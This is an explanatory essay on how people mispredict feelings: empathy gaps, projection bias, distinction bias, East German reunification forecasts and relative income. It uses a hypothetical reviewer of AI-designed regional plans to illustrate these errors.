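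Calm people underestimate how much a strong state will affect them. In one experiment by Loewenstein and colleagues, people chose between a chocolate bar and the answers to a quiz. Those who chose before trying the quiz were much more likely to take the chocolate than those who chose after the questions had made them curious. People in a strong state make the opposite error and expect to keep feeling its influence after it has passed, as when a hungry shopper fills a trolley with food she won't want after dinner. Van Boven, Loewenstein and colleagues (2013) note in *Changing Places* that researchers have demonstrated this second error less often, and suspect that calm people's errors attract more study because they bear on problems such as addiction.

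According to Van Boven and colleagues, a strong emotion changes what people notice, how close events seem, how they interpret ambiguous signs and what they feel like doing. A frightened person notices every noise in the house and takes it for an intruder. People have little insight into these effects, so they leave them out when they imagine being frightened.

The same error affects judgements about other people, because people often start by imagining themselves in the other person's place. In one study, visitors to a campus gym read about three hikers lost without food or water. Of those asked before exercising, 57 percent thought thirst would bother the hikers more than hunger. Of those asked after exercising, when they were hot and thirsty, 88 percent did. When asked how they themselves would feel, 61 percent of the first group and 92 percent of the second chose thirst, and these answers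 statistically accounted for what they said about the hikers.

People seem to project their own state less onto someone they consider unlike themselves. In another experiment that Van Boven and colleagues describe, people ate salty snacks with or without water and then judged how a lost hiker would feel. When the hiker shared their politics, 71 percent of those without water thought thirst would bother him most, compared with 20 percent of those with water. When he did not, the figures were 37 and 25 percent. People may just have thought their own thirst was a poor guide to that hiker's, so the smaller difference doesn't show that they understood him better.

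### The pain of being left out

Most of the studies so far found that people expect bad events to affect them more than they do. Empathy gaps should lead calm people to make the opposite error, and some research on social exclusion fits this. Kellogg Insight's *Downplaying Social Pain* (2011) describes five experiments by the psychologist Loran Nordgren with Kasia Banas and Geoff MacDonald. Participants played a ball-tossing computer game with two other players, both secretly controlled by the computer. Some participants received a third of the passes, while others received only a tenth, apparently few enough to make people feel left out.

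In the first experiment, players then rated how unpleasant they would find various events. Those who had been left out gave higher ratings than other players did to being rejected for a date or not being invited to a party, but not to events involving disappointment, anger or fear. In a second experiment, researchers told some players that they had done badly on a test. These players rated rejection no worse than players who had received their share of passes did, so a bad mood alone does not seem to explain the effect.

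These results show that the two groups disagree, but not which is right, because someone who has just been left out might exaggerate how bad other rejections are. Two of the other experiments are more informative because they compared people's judgements with the players' own reports. Onlookers who thought they were on a different team underestimated how much pain an excluded player felt, while onlookers on the same team did not. A week after the game, excluded players remembered their mood as better than they had rated it at the time, while included players remembered theirs accurately.

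None of the five experiments asked people to forecast how they would feel about being excluded and then excluded them. The staged job rejection came close to this, and the women expected to feel much worse than they did. So the experiments don't show that people generally underestimate how much rejection hurts. People may overestimate it when they are waiting to be judged, and underestimate it when it happens to a stranger or is in the past.

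The difference can affect what people decide to do. In the last experiment, middle school teachers played the game and then read about a boy bullying a girl. Teachers who had been left out of the game thought the bullying hurt her more, and they wanted more support for her and harsher punishment for him.

### A formula for the error

Loewenstein, O'Donoghue and Rabin (2003), in *Projection Bias in Predicting Future Utility*, turned this pattern into a model. They argue that people usually know in which direction their tastes will change but underestimate how much. They call this projection bias, and in its simplest form it is a weighted average:

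predicted utility = (1 − α) × utility under future tastes + α × utility under present tastes

Utility here means how much satisfaction a person gets from something, such as a meal or a state of health. The number α (alpha) ranges from 0, where the prediction is perfect, to 1, where the person expects her tastes to stay exactly as they are.

Suppose a plate of pasta is worth 8 to someone who is hungry and 2 to someone who is full, and α is 0.5. A woman who has just had lunch is ordering dinner for this evening, when she will be hungry. She predicts that the pasta will be worth 0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × 2 = 5, and may order too little. If she were hungry now and buying food to eat after a large meal, she would also predict 5, and would probably buy too much.

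Subtracting the true value from the prediction gives the size of the error:

error = α × (utility under present tastes − utility under future tastes)

In the model, people can overestimate or underestimate a feeling, depending on how tastes change. A healthy person judges dialysis partly by how it would feel to someone not used to it, and so expects too much misery. Someone who feels no craving judges a smoker's first day without cigarettes partly by her own indifference to them, and so expects too little misery.

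The snack study allows a rough estimate of α. Loewenstein and colleagues suggest inferring people's true preferences from the two groups who were in the same state when they chose as when they would eat. In those groups, 78 percent of hungry people and 26 percent of full people chose chocolate, a difference of 52 points. Full people choosing for a hungry afternoon were 22 points too low, which gives an α of 22/52, or 0.42. Hungry people choosing for after lunch were 16 points too high, which gives 16/52, or 0.31. This is only an illustration, because the percentage of people who choose chocolate does not measure utility.

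An experiment with coffee mugs gives similar numbers. People given a mug wanted $6.37 on average to sell it, while people without one would pay $1.85 on average. Owners guessed that buyers would pay $3.93, and buyers guessed that owners would ask $4.39. Each guess was a little less than halfway from the correct price to the guesser's own price, so α would be about 0.45. However, people in this experiment were predicting what others wanted rather than their own future tastes.

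In a 2007 article, the economists Michael Conlin, Ted O'Donoghue and Timothy Vogelsang looked for projection bias in catalogue orders for cold-weather clothing and equipment. If people order a coat on a freezing day partly because they are cold, they should more often regret it when it arrives. Customers were about 4 percent more likely to return an item if the temperature was 30°F (about 17°C) lower on the day they ordered it. That is a relative increase, so the effect on any one order is small. The researchers estimated α at roughly between a third and a half, though the estimates depend on their model of how people decide to order and return things. A cold day may also remind people that they need a coat, but that alone would give them no reason to return it.

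Loewenstein and colleagues point out that projection bias can lead people to buy too much even if they overvalue things as often as they undervalue them. Someone who turns down a coat on a warm day can still buy it on a cold one, but once she has bought it, she may be unable to return it. The same could happen with a plan that people can vote on repeatedly but cannot easily reverse, since it would only need to pass once, in a week when voters were unusually hopeful.

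### Expecting to stay the same

Hunger changes within hours, but Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson (2013) argue in *The End of History Illusion* that people also underestimate how much their values and personalities change over years. More than 19,000 people took part in their studies, most of them through the website of a French television programme about happiness.

In the largest study, 7,519 adults filled in a short personality questionnaire. They then filled it in again, either as they would have ten years earlier or as they expected to ten years later. The researchers compared, for example, the changes that 30-year-olds predicted with the changes that 40-year-olds remembered, because both concern the years from 30 to 40. At every age, people predicted less change than those ten years older remembered. Two other studies found the same for basic values and for preferences such as favourite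 food, music and hobbies.

Jarrett (2013), in *"The end of history illusion" illusion*, objects that the research relies on people's memories of themselves rather than data on actual change. If people exaggerate how different they used to be, their predictions could be right. Quoidbach and colleagues had tried to check this with 3,808 Americans who had taken a personality test twice, about ten years apart. They measured the agreement between two sets of scores, where a higher number means less change. It was 0.52 for the Americans' actual scores, 0.51 for the remembered changes and 0.65 for the predicted ones. The memories therefore seem about right, although the Americans took a different test.

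The science writer David Berreby reports another objection, from the mathematician Jordan Ellenberg. Suppose each of a woman's five favourite things has a 40 percent chance of changing in ten years. Her best answer about each one is that it will stay the same, so she predicts no changes, even though she should expect two. A woman looking back can count the two that changed. Their answers would then differ even though neither woman was mistaken about how much people change. The comparison with the Americans has the same problem, because someone who expects her personality to change but doesn't know how can hardly do better than repeat her present scores.

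The paper's supplement gives this objection some support. People answered the questions about their preferences on a four-point scale, from "certainly the same" to "certainly different", which the researchers then reduced to "same" or "different". With the full scale, which let people express doubt, the effect was still significant, but its standardised size fell from 0.19 to 0.06.

Quoidbach and colleagues also asked 1,163 people how much they had changed as a person and how much they expected to change. People again expected less change than those ten years older remembered. This avoids Ellenberg's problem because nobody had to say what would change, but it relies entirely on memory. Quoidbach and colleagues answer each objection, but never both in the same study.

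A final study asked 170 people about concert tickets. Some said they would pay an average of $129 today to see their current favourite band in ten years, while others would pay an average of only $80 to see the band that had been their favourite ten years ago. Quoidbach and colleagues conclude that people overpay because they expect their tastes to last. But the payments were hypothetical, and people may value a band less after ten years because it has got worse.

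### A calm reviewer

The experiments covered states that last minutes or hours, and none tested how well people foresee years of loneliness, boredom or fear. If projection bias works the same way for these longer states, a reviewer who is comfortable would underestimate how bad they are.

Suppose the plan for her region means that many residents will live alone and rarely meet anyone by chance. She reads it in a quiet office and will be having dinner with friends at the weekend. An evening alone is a rest for her. On an invented scale from 0 to 10, she would rate such an evening 7, and a lonely resident would rate it 2. With an α of 0.4, she predicts 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 7 = 4. If she rejects any plan for which she predicts a rating below 3, she will accept this one by mistake. Because she is judging the feelings of strangers, she would also be more like the onlookers from the other team than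 the women waiting to hear whether they had a job.

Some experiments on interrogation come closer to her task, because people had to judge a policy. Van Boven and colleagues describe how participants read about interrogators using cold, sleep deprivation or solitary confinement, and then said how painful the method was and whether it was ethical. Those who were slightly cold, tired or socially excluded as they answered were more likely to call the method torture and to say that it should be forbidden. The results suggest that approval of a policy can depend on how the people judging it feel at the time, though being uncomfortable does not necessarily make someone a better judge.

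A reviewer could also make the opposite error by forgetting about adaptation. If residents get used to living alone, she will expect them to be less happy than they are, and the two errors may partly cancel out. But she can't assume that every discomfort fades. Loewenstein and colleagues mention noise as a possible exception to their rule, because people seem to expect to get used to it but instead find it more and more irritating.

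A frightened reviewer might make the opposite mistake. If she has just read about an accident involving the machines that would run her region, she may imagine that residents would go on feeling the fear she feels now. Most of them might think about the machines as rarely as she thinks about the lift in her office.

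## Student housing and side-by-side choices: overrating differences

Even when people are calm and well fed, they can mispredict their feelings when they compare options, because comparing draws their attention to the differences. Elizabeth Dunn, Timothy Wilson and Daniel Gilbert studied this in 2003 at Harvard, where a lottery assigns students to the houses (halls of residence) they live in after their first year. Students predicted how happy they would be overall a year later, from 1 (unhappy) to 7 (happy), if they were assigned to a desirable or an undesirable house. Wilson and Gilbert report that students expected the house to make a large difference, but a year later those in desirable and undesirable houses were almost equally happy.

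The lottery makes this stronger evidence than the California survey, in which people who hated the cold could have chosen a warm university. Immune neglect may explain why students were too gloomy about the undesirable houses, but not why they were too hopeful about the desirable ones. Some students may have misread the question and predicted how they would feel about the house itself. The houses were presumably all decent places to live, and a building without heating might have made students as unhappy as they expected.

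### Why the buildings dominated the forecasts

According to The Harvard Crimson (2010), first-year students named social life, community and relationships with roommates as most important for their happiness in a house. But just before they learned their assignments, they gave much more weight to the houses' physical features, which varied a lot from house to house, while social life varied less. A second experiment suggested that students focused on the differences between houses and neglected what the houses had in common, which psychologists call an isolation effect. This resembles focalism, except that the students neglected part of life in the house itself.

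Ignoring what two options share is a sensible way to choose between them, but a poor way to predict how happy either will make someone. Suppose a student's happiness in a house depends 80 percent on her social life and 20 percent on the building. Her social life would score 6 out of 7 in either house, but one building scores 7 and the other 2. Her happiness would be 0.8 × 6 + 0.2 × 7 = 6.2 in the better building and 0.8 × 6 + 0.2 × 2 = 5.2 in the worse one. If she judges by the buildings alone, she predicts 7 and 2. She still prefers the right house, but she expects a difference of five points instead of one, and might give up far too much to live in the better building.

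Living in student housing may not correct the mistake. Shin, Kim and Suh (2017) asked new students in Korea what would affect their satisfaction with their dormitory. Most thought the facilities, or having the same habits as their roommate, would matter more than the roommate's happiness. Students already living in dormitories thought the same. Yet only the roommate's happiness significantly predicted residents' satisfaction. If the rooms were much alike, though, the facilities could hardly have explained why some residents were more satisfied than others.

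Odermatt and Stutzer (2020), in *Does the Dream of Home Ownership Rest upon Biased Beliefs?*, found that people who moved into a home they had bought were more satisfied with their lives, but had overestimated the long-term gain. In UBC News' *The psychology of buying and selling a house* (2016), Dunn advises buyers to consider how each home would shape their social relationships, because they can easily get caught up in comparing physical features.

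### Two ways of judging

*Distinction Bias* (Hsee and Zhang, 2004) gives a more general account of how comparison distorts forecasts. People usually choose in joint evaluation, where they see several options at once and can compare them. They then live with their choice in something close to separate evaluation, where they see only one option. A buyer compares the kitchens of five houses, but after she moves in, she cooks in one of them and seldom thinks about the others.

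Hsee and Zhang describe joint and separate evaluation with two curves, each plotting how good something seems against how much of it there is. For salary, the joint evaluation curve climbs steadily, because anyone can see that $70,000 is more than $60,000. The separate evaluation curve looks more like a single step. People can tell whether a salary is good or bad, but not how good or how bad, so the curve is nearly flat except around a reference point, where bad turns into good.

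Two values on the same side of the reference point differ only in degree, such as house sizes of 3,000 and 4,000 square feet if both seem big enough. Values on opposite sides differ in kind, such as an interesting job and a tedious one. Distinction bias is the tendency to overrate a difference of degree when comparing options side by side, though it matters little to someone living with only one of them. The bias should not affect differences of kind, because these still matter to someone who has nothing to compare.

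Whether two numbers differ in degree or in kind can depend on a person's reference point. Returns of 2 and 20 percent on an investment are both gains, but an investor who knows that the average return was 11 percent will see 2 percent as bad and 20 percent as good. This makes the theory harder to test, because a researcher who chose the reference point after seeing the results could explain almost any result.

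### Poems and words

In one experiment, 249 students imagined selling a book of their own poems on campus. Some saw four possible sales figures and predicted, on a scale from 1 to 9, how happy each would make them. The others each saw a single figure.

| Copies sold | Seeing all four figures | Seeing one figure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1.66 | 2.18 |
| 80 | 3.34 | 7.14 |
| 160 | 6.26 | 7.57 |
| 240 | 8.54 | 7.86 |

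Students who saw all four sales figures expected to be 5.2 points happier with 240 sales than with 80. Among students who each saw only one figure, the difference was 0.72 points. Comparison also made people underrate the difference between selling no copies and selling some. Students who considered 80 sales alone were delighted that anyone had bought their poems, though 80 looks like a failure beside 240.

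Participants in this experiment only imagined selling books, so it compares two kinds of imagined feeling. Some of the gap may also come from how people use a scale, since people who rate four outcomes on the same nine points will probably spread out their answers to show which they prefer.

When Hsee and Zhang replaced sales with a professor's grade for the book, from A to D, the two curves almost coincided. Students know how good a B is without seeing the other grades. The bias therefore occurs only with things that are hard to judge without a comparison, though Hsee and Zhang believe most things are.

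In their next experiment, with 360 students, some compared four reading tasks and predicted how they would feel after each, while others actually did one of the tasks.

| Task | Predicted when comparing all four | Reported after doing one |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 25 unpleasant words | 3.33 | 4.64 |
| 10 unpleasant words | 4.00 | 4.62 |
| 10 pleasant words | 6.03 | 6.69 |
| 25 pleasant words | 6.73 | 6.27 |

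Students who compared the tasks expected a longer list of unpleasant words to make them feel noticeably worse and a longer list of pleasant words to make them feel noticeably better, but length made no significant difference. They were right about the difference between pleasant and unpleasant words. Another group predicted how they would feel about one task without seeing the others, and their predictions were close to the feelings reported by students who did the task. The error therefore seemed to come from comparing the tasks rather than from forecasting itself.

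### A bad memory and a bigger chocolate

The chocolate experiment, with 243 students at a university in eastern China, tested whether distinction bias leads people to choose badly. The options were to write about a failure in their lives while eating a 15-gram chocolate, or about a success while eating a 5-gram one. These options differed in the kind of memory but only in the amount of chocolate.

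Some students chose a task for themselves, and others chose for students who would never know there was an alternative. In both groups, 65 percent picked writing about a failure and getting the bigger chocolate. The remaining students had no choice and did one task or the other. On a scale from −4 to 4, the average mood was 2.41 among those who wrote about a success and −0.71 among those who wrote about a failure. Students who had chosen for themselves showed the same pattern (2.61 and 0.09), though they may have differed in ways that affected both their choice and their mood.

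The table shows the expected and actual differences in happiness for the students who had no choice.

| | Expected by those choosing for them | Reported |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Writing about a success instead of a failure | 2.71 | 4.52 |
| Eating the big chocolate instead of the small one | 2.20 | −0.29 (not significant) |

The chocolate figure calls for some caution, because everyone who ate the large chocolate was writing about a failure at the time. The bad memory may have kept it from giving more pleasure than the small one. Even so, the choice would be no better, because the students received the chocolate and the memory together.

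The choosers might have cared about something other than happiness, such as getting more chocolate. To check, Hsee and Zhang asked 33 more students which option would make others happier, and 66 percent chose the failure with the bigger chocolate. Students who had been given only one option predicted their own feelings accurately just before they started (2.52 for the success and −0.65 for the failure). They had not yet eaten or written anything either, so lack of experience does not explain the choosers' mistake.

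This experiment also shows why ranking outcomes correctly may not be enough. Nearly everyone would rather remember a success and have more chocolate than less. The choosers went wrong when they had to weigh one against the other, which requires knowing how large each difference is.

Hsee and Zhang report a similar result with noises and pictures. People choosing between the two options preferred a 72-decibel noise with a picture of an ugly adult to a 78-decibel noise with a picture of a cute baby. Among people who experienced only one of the options, those who got the louder noise and the baby picture were happier.

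### What the replication found

Anvari, Olsen and colleagues (2021), in *Misprediction of affective outcomes due to different evaluation modes*, repeated the poem and word experiments with 824 online participants. In the poem experiment, people who compared the sales figures again overrated the differences between 80, 160 and 240 copies, but not the difference between 0 and 80. The word result did not replicate, because people who compared the tasks did not consistently overrate the effect of a longer list.

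Participants in the replication copied and pasted the words instead of reading them, which may have changed how the task felt. Still, the replication reproduced the result in which everyone only imagined the outcome, but not the one involving a real task. Anvari and colleagues did not repeat the chocolate experiment. FORRT's *Distinction Bias*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists only their attempt and records its outcome as mixed. There is good evidence that people rate differences of degree as larger when they see the options together, but the evidence that this leads them to choose what makes them less happy comes mainly from one research team.

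### Twenty hours of work or fifteen

Suppose the reviewer has to choose between two plans for her region. Under plan A, work is optional, and people who take a job work 20 hours a week. Under plan B, every adult has to work 15 hours a week. Incomes are the same. The hours differ in degree, since both are far below the week she is used to, but optional and required work differ in kind. The numbers below are invented happiness scores from 0 to 10, and they assume that residents like being free to refuse work.

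| | Predicted by a reviewer comparing the plans | Felt by residents living under one plan |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Five fewer hours of work | 2.0 in favour of B | 0.3 in favour of B |
| Work is optional | 1.5 in favour of A | 1.5 in favour of A |
| Overall | B by 0.5 | A by 1.2 |

Seeing the plans side by side makes the reviewer overrate the five-hour difference. Five hours is a quarter of the 20-hour week, but residents working 20 hours would have no 15-hour week to compare it with and would mostly feel that they don't work much. Residents with compulsory jobs would know that they had to work without comparing plans. The reviewer therefore picks B, although residents would be happier under A. She might even underrate the freedom to refuse work, as the students choosing for others underrated the effect of the memories.

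The example depends on where people's reference point lies. If 15 hours fit into school mornings and 20 do not, the difference would be one of kind, and parents would feel it every week. Five extra hours could also improve residents' lives even if they never compared the plans, because they could spend the time sleeping or seeing friends. Selling more imaginary poems had no such effects. A reviewer should therefore ask what residents would do with the extra hours before dismissing the difference as one of degree.

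### What comparison reveals

Some important features are hard to judge without a comparison. Hsee (1996), in *The Evaluability Hypothesis*, studied choices in which one feature is easy to judge alone and another is not. In one experiment, students considered two candidates for a programming job. One had more experience with a special computer language, and the other had better university grades. Students who saw both candidates would pay the experienced one more, but among students who saw only one, the candidate with better grades got the higher offers. These students could tell whether the grades were good, but not whether the candidate had a lot of experience. Across four experiments, Hsee found that people's preferences could reverse depending on whether they saw the options together or separately.

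An employer who needs a programmer would probably do better to compare two candidates side by side. Similarly, a reviewer who reads that appeals against a machine's decision take 40 days may not know whether that is slow. If appeals would take five days under another plan, she can see that 40 days is slow, and she may ask what a family would live on while waiting.

Hsee and Zhang recommend judging options in the way people will later experience them. Someone buying a dress for a party should compare dresses, because the guests will compare them too. Someone buying loudspeakers should not listen to them side by side. She may pay for a slight difference in sound that she would never notice at home, and then have to look at an ugly pair every day. They suggest putting the pairs in separate rooms, writing down an impression of the first, and having a cup of tea before listening to the second.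 They did not test this advice. They also recommend comparing options when the aim is not a pleasant experience, such as when a college wants to admit its most able applicants.

Judging each plan on its own is better for predicting how residents will feel on an ordinary day, provided they will not be comparing themselves with people living under another plan. Comparing plans is better for checking safety, costs and legal rights, which matter whether or not residents think about them. A reviewer with dozens of AI-designed plans to choose from will probably compare them anyway. Even with a single plan, she can hardly avoid comparing it with the life she has now.

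## East Germany after reunification: predicting a change that reaches everyone

Most of the forecasts discussed so far concerned a change in one person's life. A student assigned to an undesirable house, for example, was still at the same university. When East and West Germany reunified in October 1990, about 16 million East Germans got a new currency, new laws and often a new employer, and so did nearly everyone they knew.

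*How Well Do Individuals Predict Their Future Life Satisfaction?* (Frijters, Haisken-DeNew and Shields, 2003) compares the life satisfaction that 2,725 East Germans aged 21 to 64 forecast between 1991 and 1994 with what they reported five years later, both on a scale from 0 to 10. The data come from the German panel that Odermatt and Stutzer later used to study widowhood and job loss.

| Forecast | East: expected | East: reported | East: error | West: error |
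| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1991, for 1996 | 7.31 | 6.38 | +0.93 | +0.29 |
| 1992, for 1997 | 6.97 | 6.33 | +0.64 | +0.27 |
| 1993, for 1998 | 6.74 | 6.41 | +0.33 | +0.07 |
| 1994, for 1999 | 6.58 | 6.55 | +0.03 | +0.08 |

(The paper prints a minus sign before the last two West German errors, but its own averages give small positive ones.)

In 1991, East Germans expected that within five years they would be about as satisfied with their lives as West Germans already were. They were too optimistic by almost one point. The error had disappeared by 1994, mostly because people lowered their expectations. Between the first and last measurements, expected satisfaction fell by 0.73 points, while reported satisfaction rose by only 0.17. The final article, *How well do individuals predict their future life satisfaction?* (2009), describes the same pattern.

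The 1991 forecasts may not reflect people's hopes at their highest, because the Berlin Wall had fallen more than a year earlier. But people often view a policy more favorably once it is in force, which could have made these forecasts more optimistic.

Individual forecasts remained poor even after the average error had disappeared. The variances in the paper imply that a typical person's forecast was off by about 2.3 points in 1991 and 2.0 in 1994, and that the correlation between forecasts and later reports rose from 0.30 to 0.37. Frijters and colleagues take this as a sign of learning, but the improvement is modest. They also note that East Germany was in recession in 1994 and booming in 1999, so the near-perfect average for 1994 may be partly luck. People who were out of work in 1994 made forecasts that were too pessimistic compared with those of people who had jobs.

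### Who was most mistaken

Young people, people with less schooling and parents with several children overestimated their future satisfaction the most. With other characteristics held equal, a 25-year-old was about 0.4 points more over-optimistic than a 45-year-old. The age difference probably has little to do with reunification, because young Germans also tend to expect too much in ordinary times, and it grew over the four years while the average error shrank.

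In 1991, East Germans who had moved to the West were more over-optimistic than similar people who had stayed, by 1.35 points. People who lived near the old border were more over-optimistic than other East Germans, by 0.29 points. Both differences had mostly faded by 1994. Former members of the Communist Party were no more or less accurate than anyone else.

Together, these characteristics accounted for only about 2 percent of the squared error in 1991. The excess optimism that East Germans shared accounted for about 20 percent, and the rest varied from person to person for reasons the survey did not capture.

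### Why they were too hopeful

East Germans may have been wrong about the economy. A popular slogan asked Helmut Kohl, the West German chancellor, to take them by the hand and lead them to the "economic wonderland". Many factories closed, and by 1996 official unemployment in the East was above 15 percent. Someone who expected a secure job and then lost it would have been wrong about what would happen, but not necessarily about how it would feel. Frijters and colleagues concede that they cannot tell from their data whether a whole population shared a forecasting error or was hit by a shock that nobody foresaw.

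The economist Richard Easterlin offers a different explanation, which is that people judge the extra money they expect by what they want today. By the time they can afford the car they wanted, they want a better one. People who overlook these rising aspirations, which resemble adaptation, will expect too much from a higher income.

Easterlin also argued that people typically expect to be happier in the future, and Frijters and colleagues tested this claim. From 1991 to 1999, only 44 percent of East Germans expected to be more satisfied in five years. About 35 percent expected no change, and 21 percent expected to be less satisfied. Even in 1991, 27 percent expected no improvement. This counts against Easterlin's claim about expectations, but it doesn't show that aspirations stay fixed, because many of the people who expected no improvement may not have expected more money.

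East Germans may also have changed whom they compared themselves with. Psychologists use the term social comparison for judging one's own situation by how others are doing. Before 1990, a woman with a small flat and a Trabant was doing as well as most people she knew. Afterwards she might compare herself with a richer cousin in Hanover and feel poorer than she had expected, even if her income rose exactly as she had predicted.

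This explanation fits the large errors among people who moved west or lived near the border, who presumably saw more of how West Germans lived. But those who moved may have had unusually high hopes to begin with, or may have found worse jobs than they had imagined.

To separate these causes, researchers would need to know what income each person had expected and whom they compared themselves with, but the analysis includes neither. If people whose incomes rose as much as they had expected were still disappointed, wrong beliefs about the economy could not be the whole explanation. The speed of the correction may suggest that the economy mattered most, because anyone can see a factory close, whereas people seem to learn little from experience about how they adapt. This evidence is weak, though, because by 1994 East Germans had also had several years to compare themselves with West Germans.

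### A model of relative income

A simple formula shows how much difference comparison could make:

wellbeing = a × ln(income) + b × ln(income / average income)

The natural logarithm, ln, makes every doubling of income count the same, whether from 10,000 to 20,000 or from 50,000 to 100,000. The weight a applies to what the income can buy, and b to how it compares with other people's. This illustration uses 0.3 for a and 0.7 for b.

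If one person's income doubles and nobody else's changes, both parts of the formula increase, and she gains 0.3 × 0.69 + 0.7 × 0.69 = 0.69. If everyone's income doubles, the ratio of her income to the average stays the same, and she gains only 0.3 × 0.69 = 0.21. If she imagines only her own rise in this second case, she will predict more than three times the true gain, even if she knows exactly how a pay rise feels.

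East Germans may have switched from comparing their incomes with an East German average to comparing them with a West German one. Suppose a woman earns 100, the same as the people around her. Her income rises to 150, but she now compares it with a West German average of 250. The change in her wellbeing is 0.3 × ln(1.5) + 0.7 × ln(150/250), or about −0.24, so she is less satisfied despite earning 50% more. These figures are invented, and actual satisfaction in the East rose during the 1990s.

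The formula also shows why a rating taken after five years cannot separate comparison from rising aspirations. Suppose "average income" is replaced with "the income she is used to", and her own income doubles. At first she gains 0.69. Once she is used to the money, the gain falls to 0.21, the same as in the original formula when everyone's income doubles. The two explanations differ only in the years before that, when rising aspirations should make satisfaction jump and then fade, while comparison should hold the gain at 0.21 from the start. Satisfaction in the East did not jump and fade, but incomes changed several times over the decade, so this is weak evidence about aspirations.

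### How much other people's incomes matter

The size of the error depends on b, and estimates of b vary widely. Sara Solnick and David Hemenway (1998) asked 257 people at Harvard's School of Public Health to choose between two worlds with the same prices. They could earn $50,000 a year while others earned $25,000, or $100,000 while others earned $200,000. About half preferred the lower income that put them ahead. Far fewer made the equivalent choice about holidays. In *Revisiting Positional Choice*, Behringer, Endres and van Treeck (2024) gave similar choices to a large German sample. People were most likely to choose being ahead when the choice was about household income or their children's IQ.

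These are choices between imagined worlds, so they show what people think they would prefer, not how they would feel. Comparing the two worlds side by side may also make the difference in rank more striking. The critique *Is relative income of overriding importance for individuals?* argues that the answers depend on how a survey is designed and how much respondents know, and that people care more about real income than relative income when they make actual choices.

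Erzo Luttmer (2005) used reported happiness instead. He matched Americans' survey responses with average earnings in their areas. When neighbours earned more, people were less happy, by about as much as if their own income had fallen by a similar amount. That would put almost all the weight in the formula on b. The effect was stronger among people who spent more time with their neighbours.

However, *Where the streets have no name*, a later American study, found no effect of local incomes on wellbeing once it accounted for people's own income. Its participants were much more likely to compare their incomes with those of family, friends, co-workers and people their own age than with those of people on their street. *Local Neighbors as Positives, Regional Neighbors as Negatives* (2016) found that having richer people close by goes with greater wellbeing, but having them elsewhere in the region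 goes with lower wellbeing. Others' incomes can make people envious, but they can also pay for better public services, raise the cost of living or make people hopeful about their own prospects.

Norway provided a way to study income comparison without a change in incomes. Tax records there had long been public, but in 2001 newspapers put them online, and people could easily look up what their neighbours and colleagues earned. Ricardo Perez-Truglia (2020) compared people with better and worse internet access before and after 2001. He estimated that putting the records online widened the happiness gap between richer and poorer Norwegians by 29 percent and the gap in life satisfaction by 21 percent. Better schools or higher prices are unlikely explanations, because the change was in how much people knew about each other's incomes.

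More recent survey experiments give relative income a much smaller weight than Luttmer's study does. In *Feeling Rich or Looking Rich?*, Bottan, Perez-Truglia and colleagues (2025) gave 4,934 Americans hypothetical choices about income, school grades or car safety. In the researchers' preferred version, about income, people earned a bonus for guessing what most others would choose, which made it less embarrassing to admit caring about status. The answers implied that people would give up 0.164 percent of their own income to make the average income 1 percent lower. This number is b / (a + b) in the formula, so the relative part would have about 16 percent of the weight. People would give up more, 0.259 percent, to have others think their income was 1 percent higher. Some would pay to make other people richer. The estimates assume that people guess others' choices by consulting their own preferences.

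Comparisons between countries also suggest that b is fairly small. Within a country, everyone faces the same average, so the link between income and wellbeing reflects a + b. Between countries, the link reflects only a, because the average person earns the average income and the second part of the formula is zero. If a were 0.3 and b were 0.7, the link between countries should be less than a third as strong as the link within them. Stevenson and Wolfers (2008), in *Economic Growth and Subjective Well-Being*, found that the two were similar. They also found no income above which richer countries stopped being happier, and happiness tended to rise as economies grew. They conclude that absolute income clearly matters and that comparison has a more limited role. But rich countries differ from poor ones in other ways, such as health and government, which could strengthen the link between countries.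 People may also compare themselves with foreigners, as East Germans apparently did.

The table shows what different weights would mean if a and b add up to 1.

| Weight on relative income (b) | Gain if one person's income doubles | Gain if everyone's doubles |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.16, from Bottan and colleagues | 0.69 | 0.58 |
| 0.70, the illustration above | 0.69 | 0.21 |
| About 1, from Luttmer | 0.69 | About 0 |

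The figure of 0.7 is probably too high for income in general. At 0.16, someone who ignored other people's gains would overestimate her own by about a fifth, a much smaller mistake.

### Leaving TikTok alone or together

What other people do can matter even more for a product that people use together. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025) asked American college students to put a price on giving up TikTok or Instagram for four weeks, with real money depending on their answers. Students first considered leaving while others kept their accounts, then everyone leaving at once. A brief on the paper's 2023 version gives these average amounts for active users.

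| | TikTok | Instagram |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Payment they would need to leave alone | $59 | $47 |
| Amount they would pay for everyone, including themselves, to leave | $28 | $10 |

The platforms are worth a good deal to their users by the measure in the first row, but users would be better off without them by the measure in the second. By the second measure, TikTok left 64 percent of its active users worse off than if it did not exist, and Instagram 48 percent. *I'll pay money to get rid of social media* reports that the 2024 version put the shares at 60 and 46 percent.

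*Product market traps in social media* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2026) reports that fear of missing out is the most common reason students give for using something they wish nobody had. A student who deletes TikTok while her friends keep it will not understand their jokes, but if they all delete it, there will be no TikTok jokes for her to miss. Giving up the app for four weeks would therefore be quite different for her in the two cases.

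The students gave their valuations in advance, so the comparison does not show whether they would have felt better after everyone left. Their friends would also have gone somewhere else. *Measuring Markets for Network Goods* (Bursztyn, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025) found that people valued other social apps substantially more if a ban removed everyone from TikTok than if only one user left. To predict life without TikTok, a student would need to guess which app her friends would open next. Four weeks may also be too short for people to build new habits, such as meeting in person.

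### Why one forecast cannot stand for everyone

Suppose a campus has 1,000 TikTok users, and each would need $59 to give up the app for four weeks while the others kept using it. Together, they would pay $28,000 to have it closed for everyone for those four weeks. Each $59 answer may be correct, but their $59,000 total is not the cost of closing the app. Each answer assumes that the other 999 people carry on as before, which cannot be true when the app closes for everyone.

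The error can also make a change look worse than it would be. In a study of British households, Andrew Clark (2003) found that unemployment hurt people less when more of those around them were unemployed too. Multiplying one person's distress by the number of people who lose their jobs could therefore overstate the harm. In other cases, multiplying would understate it. One family leaving a village hardly affects the neighbours, but if most families leave, the shop closes and those who stay lose it.

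The plan for the reviewer's region gives every adult the same income. Suppose it is twice the present average. With the illustrative weights of 0.3 and 0.7, someone who now earns the average would gain 0.21. Someone who earns half the average would gain 0.90, because her income would quadruple and she would no longer be behind anyone. Someone who earns twice the average would keep the same income but lose 0.49, because she would no longer be ahead. If the reviewer is well paid, she would learn little about most residents by imagining herself in the region, even if she judged her own feelings perfectly.

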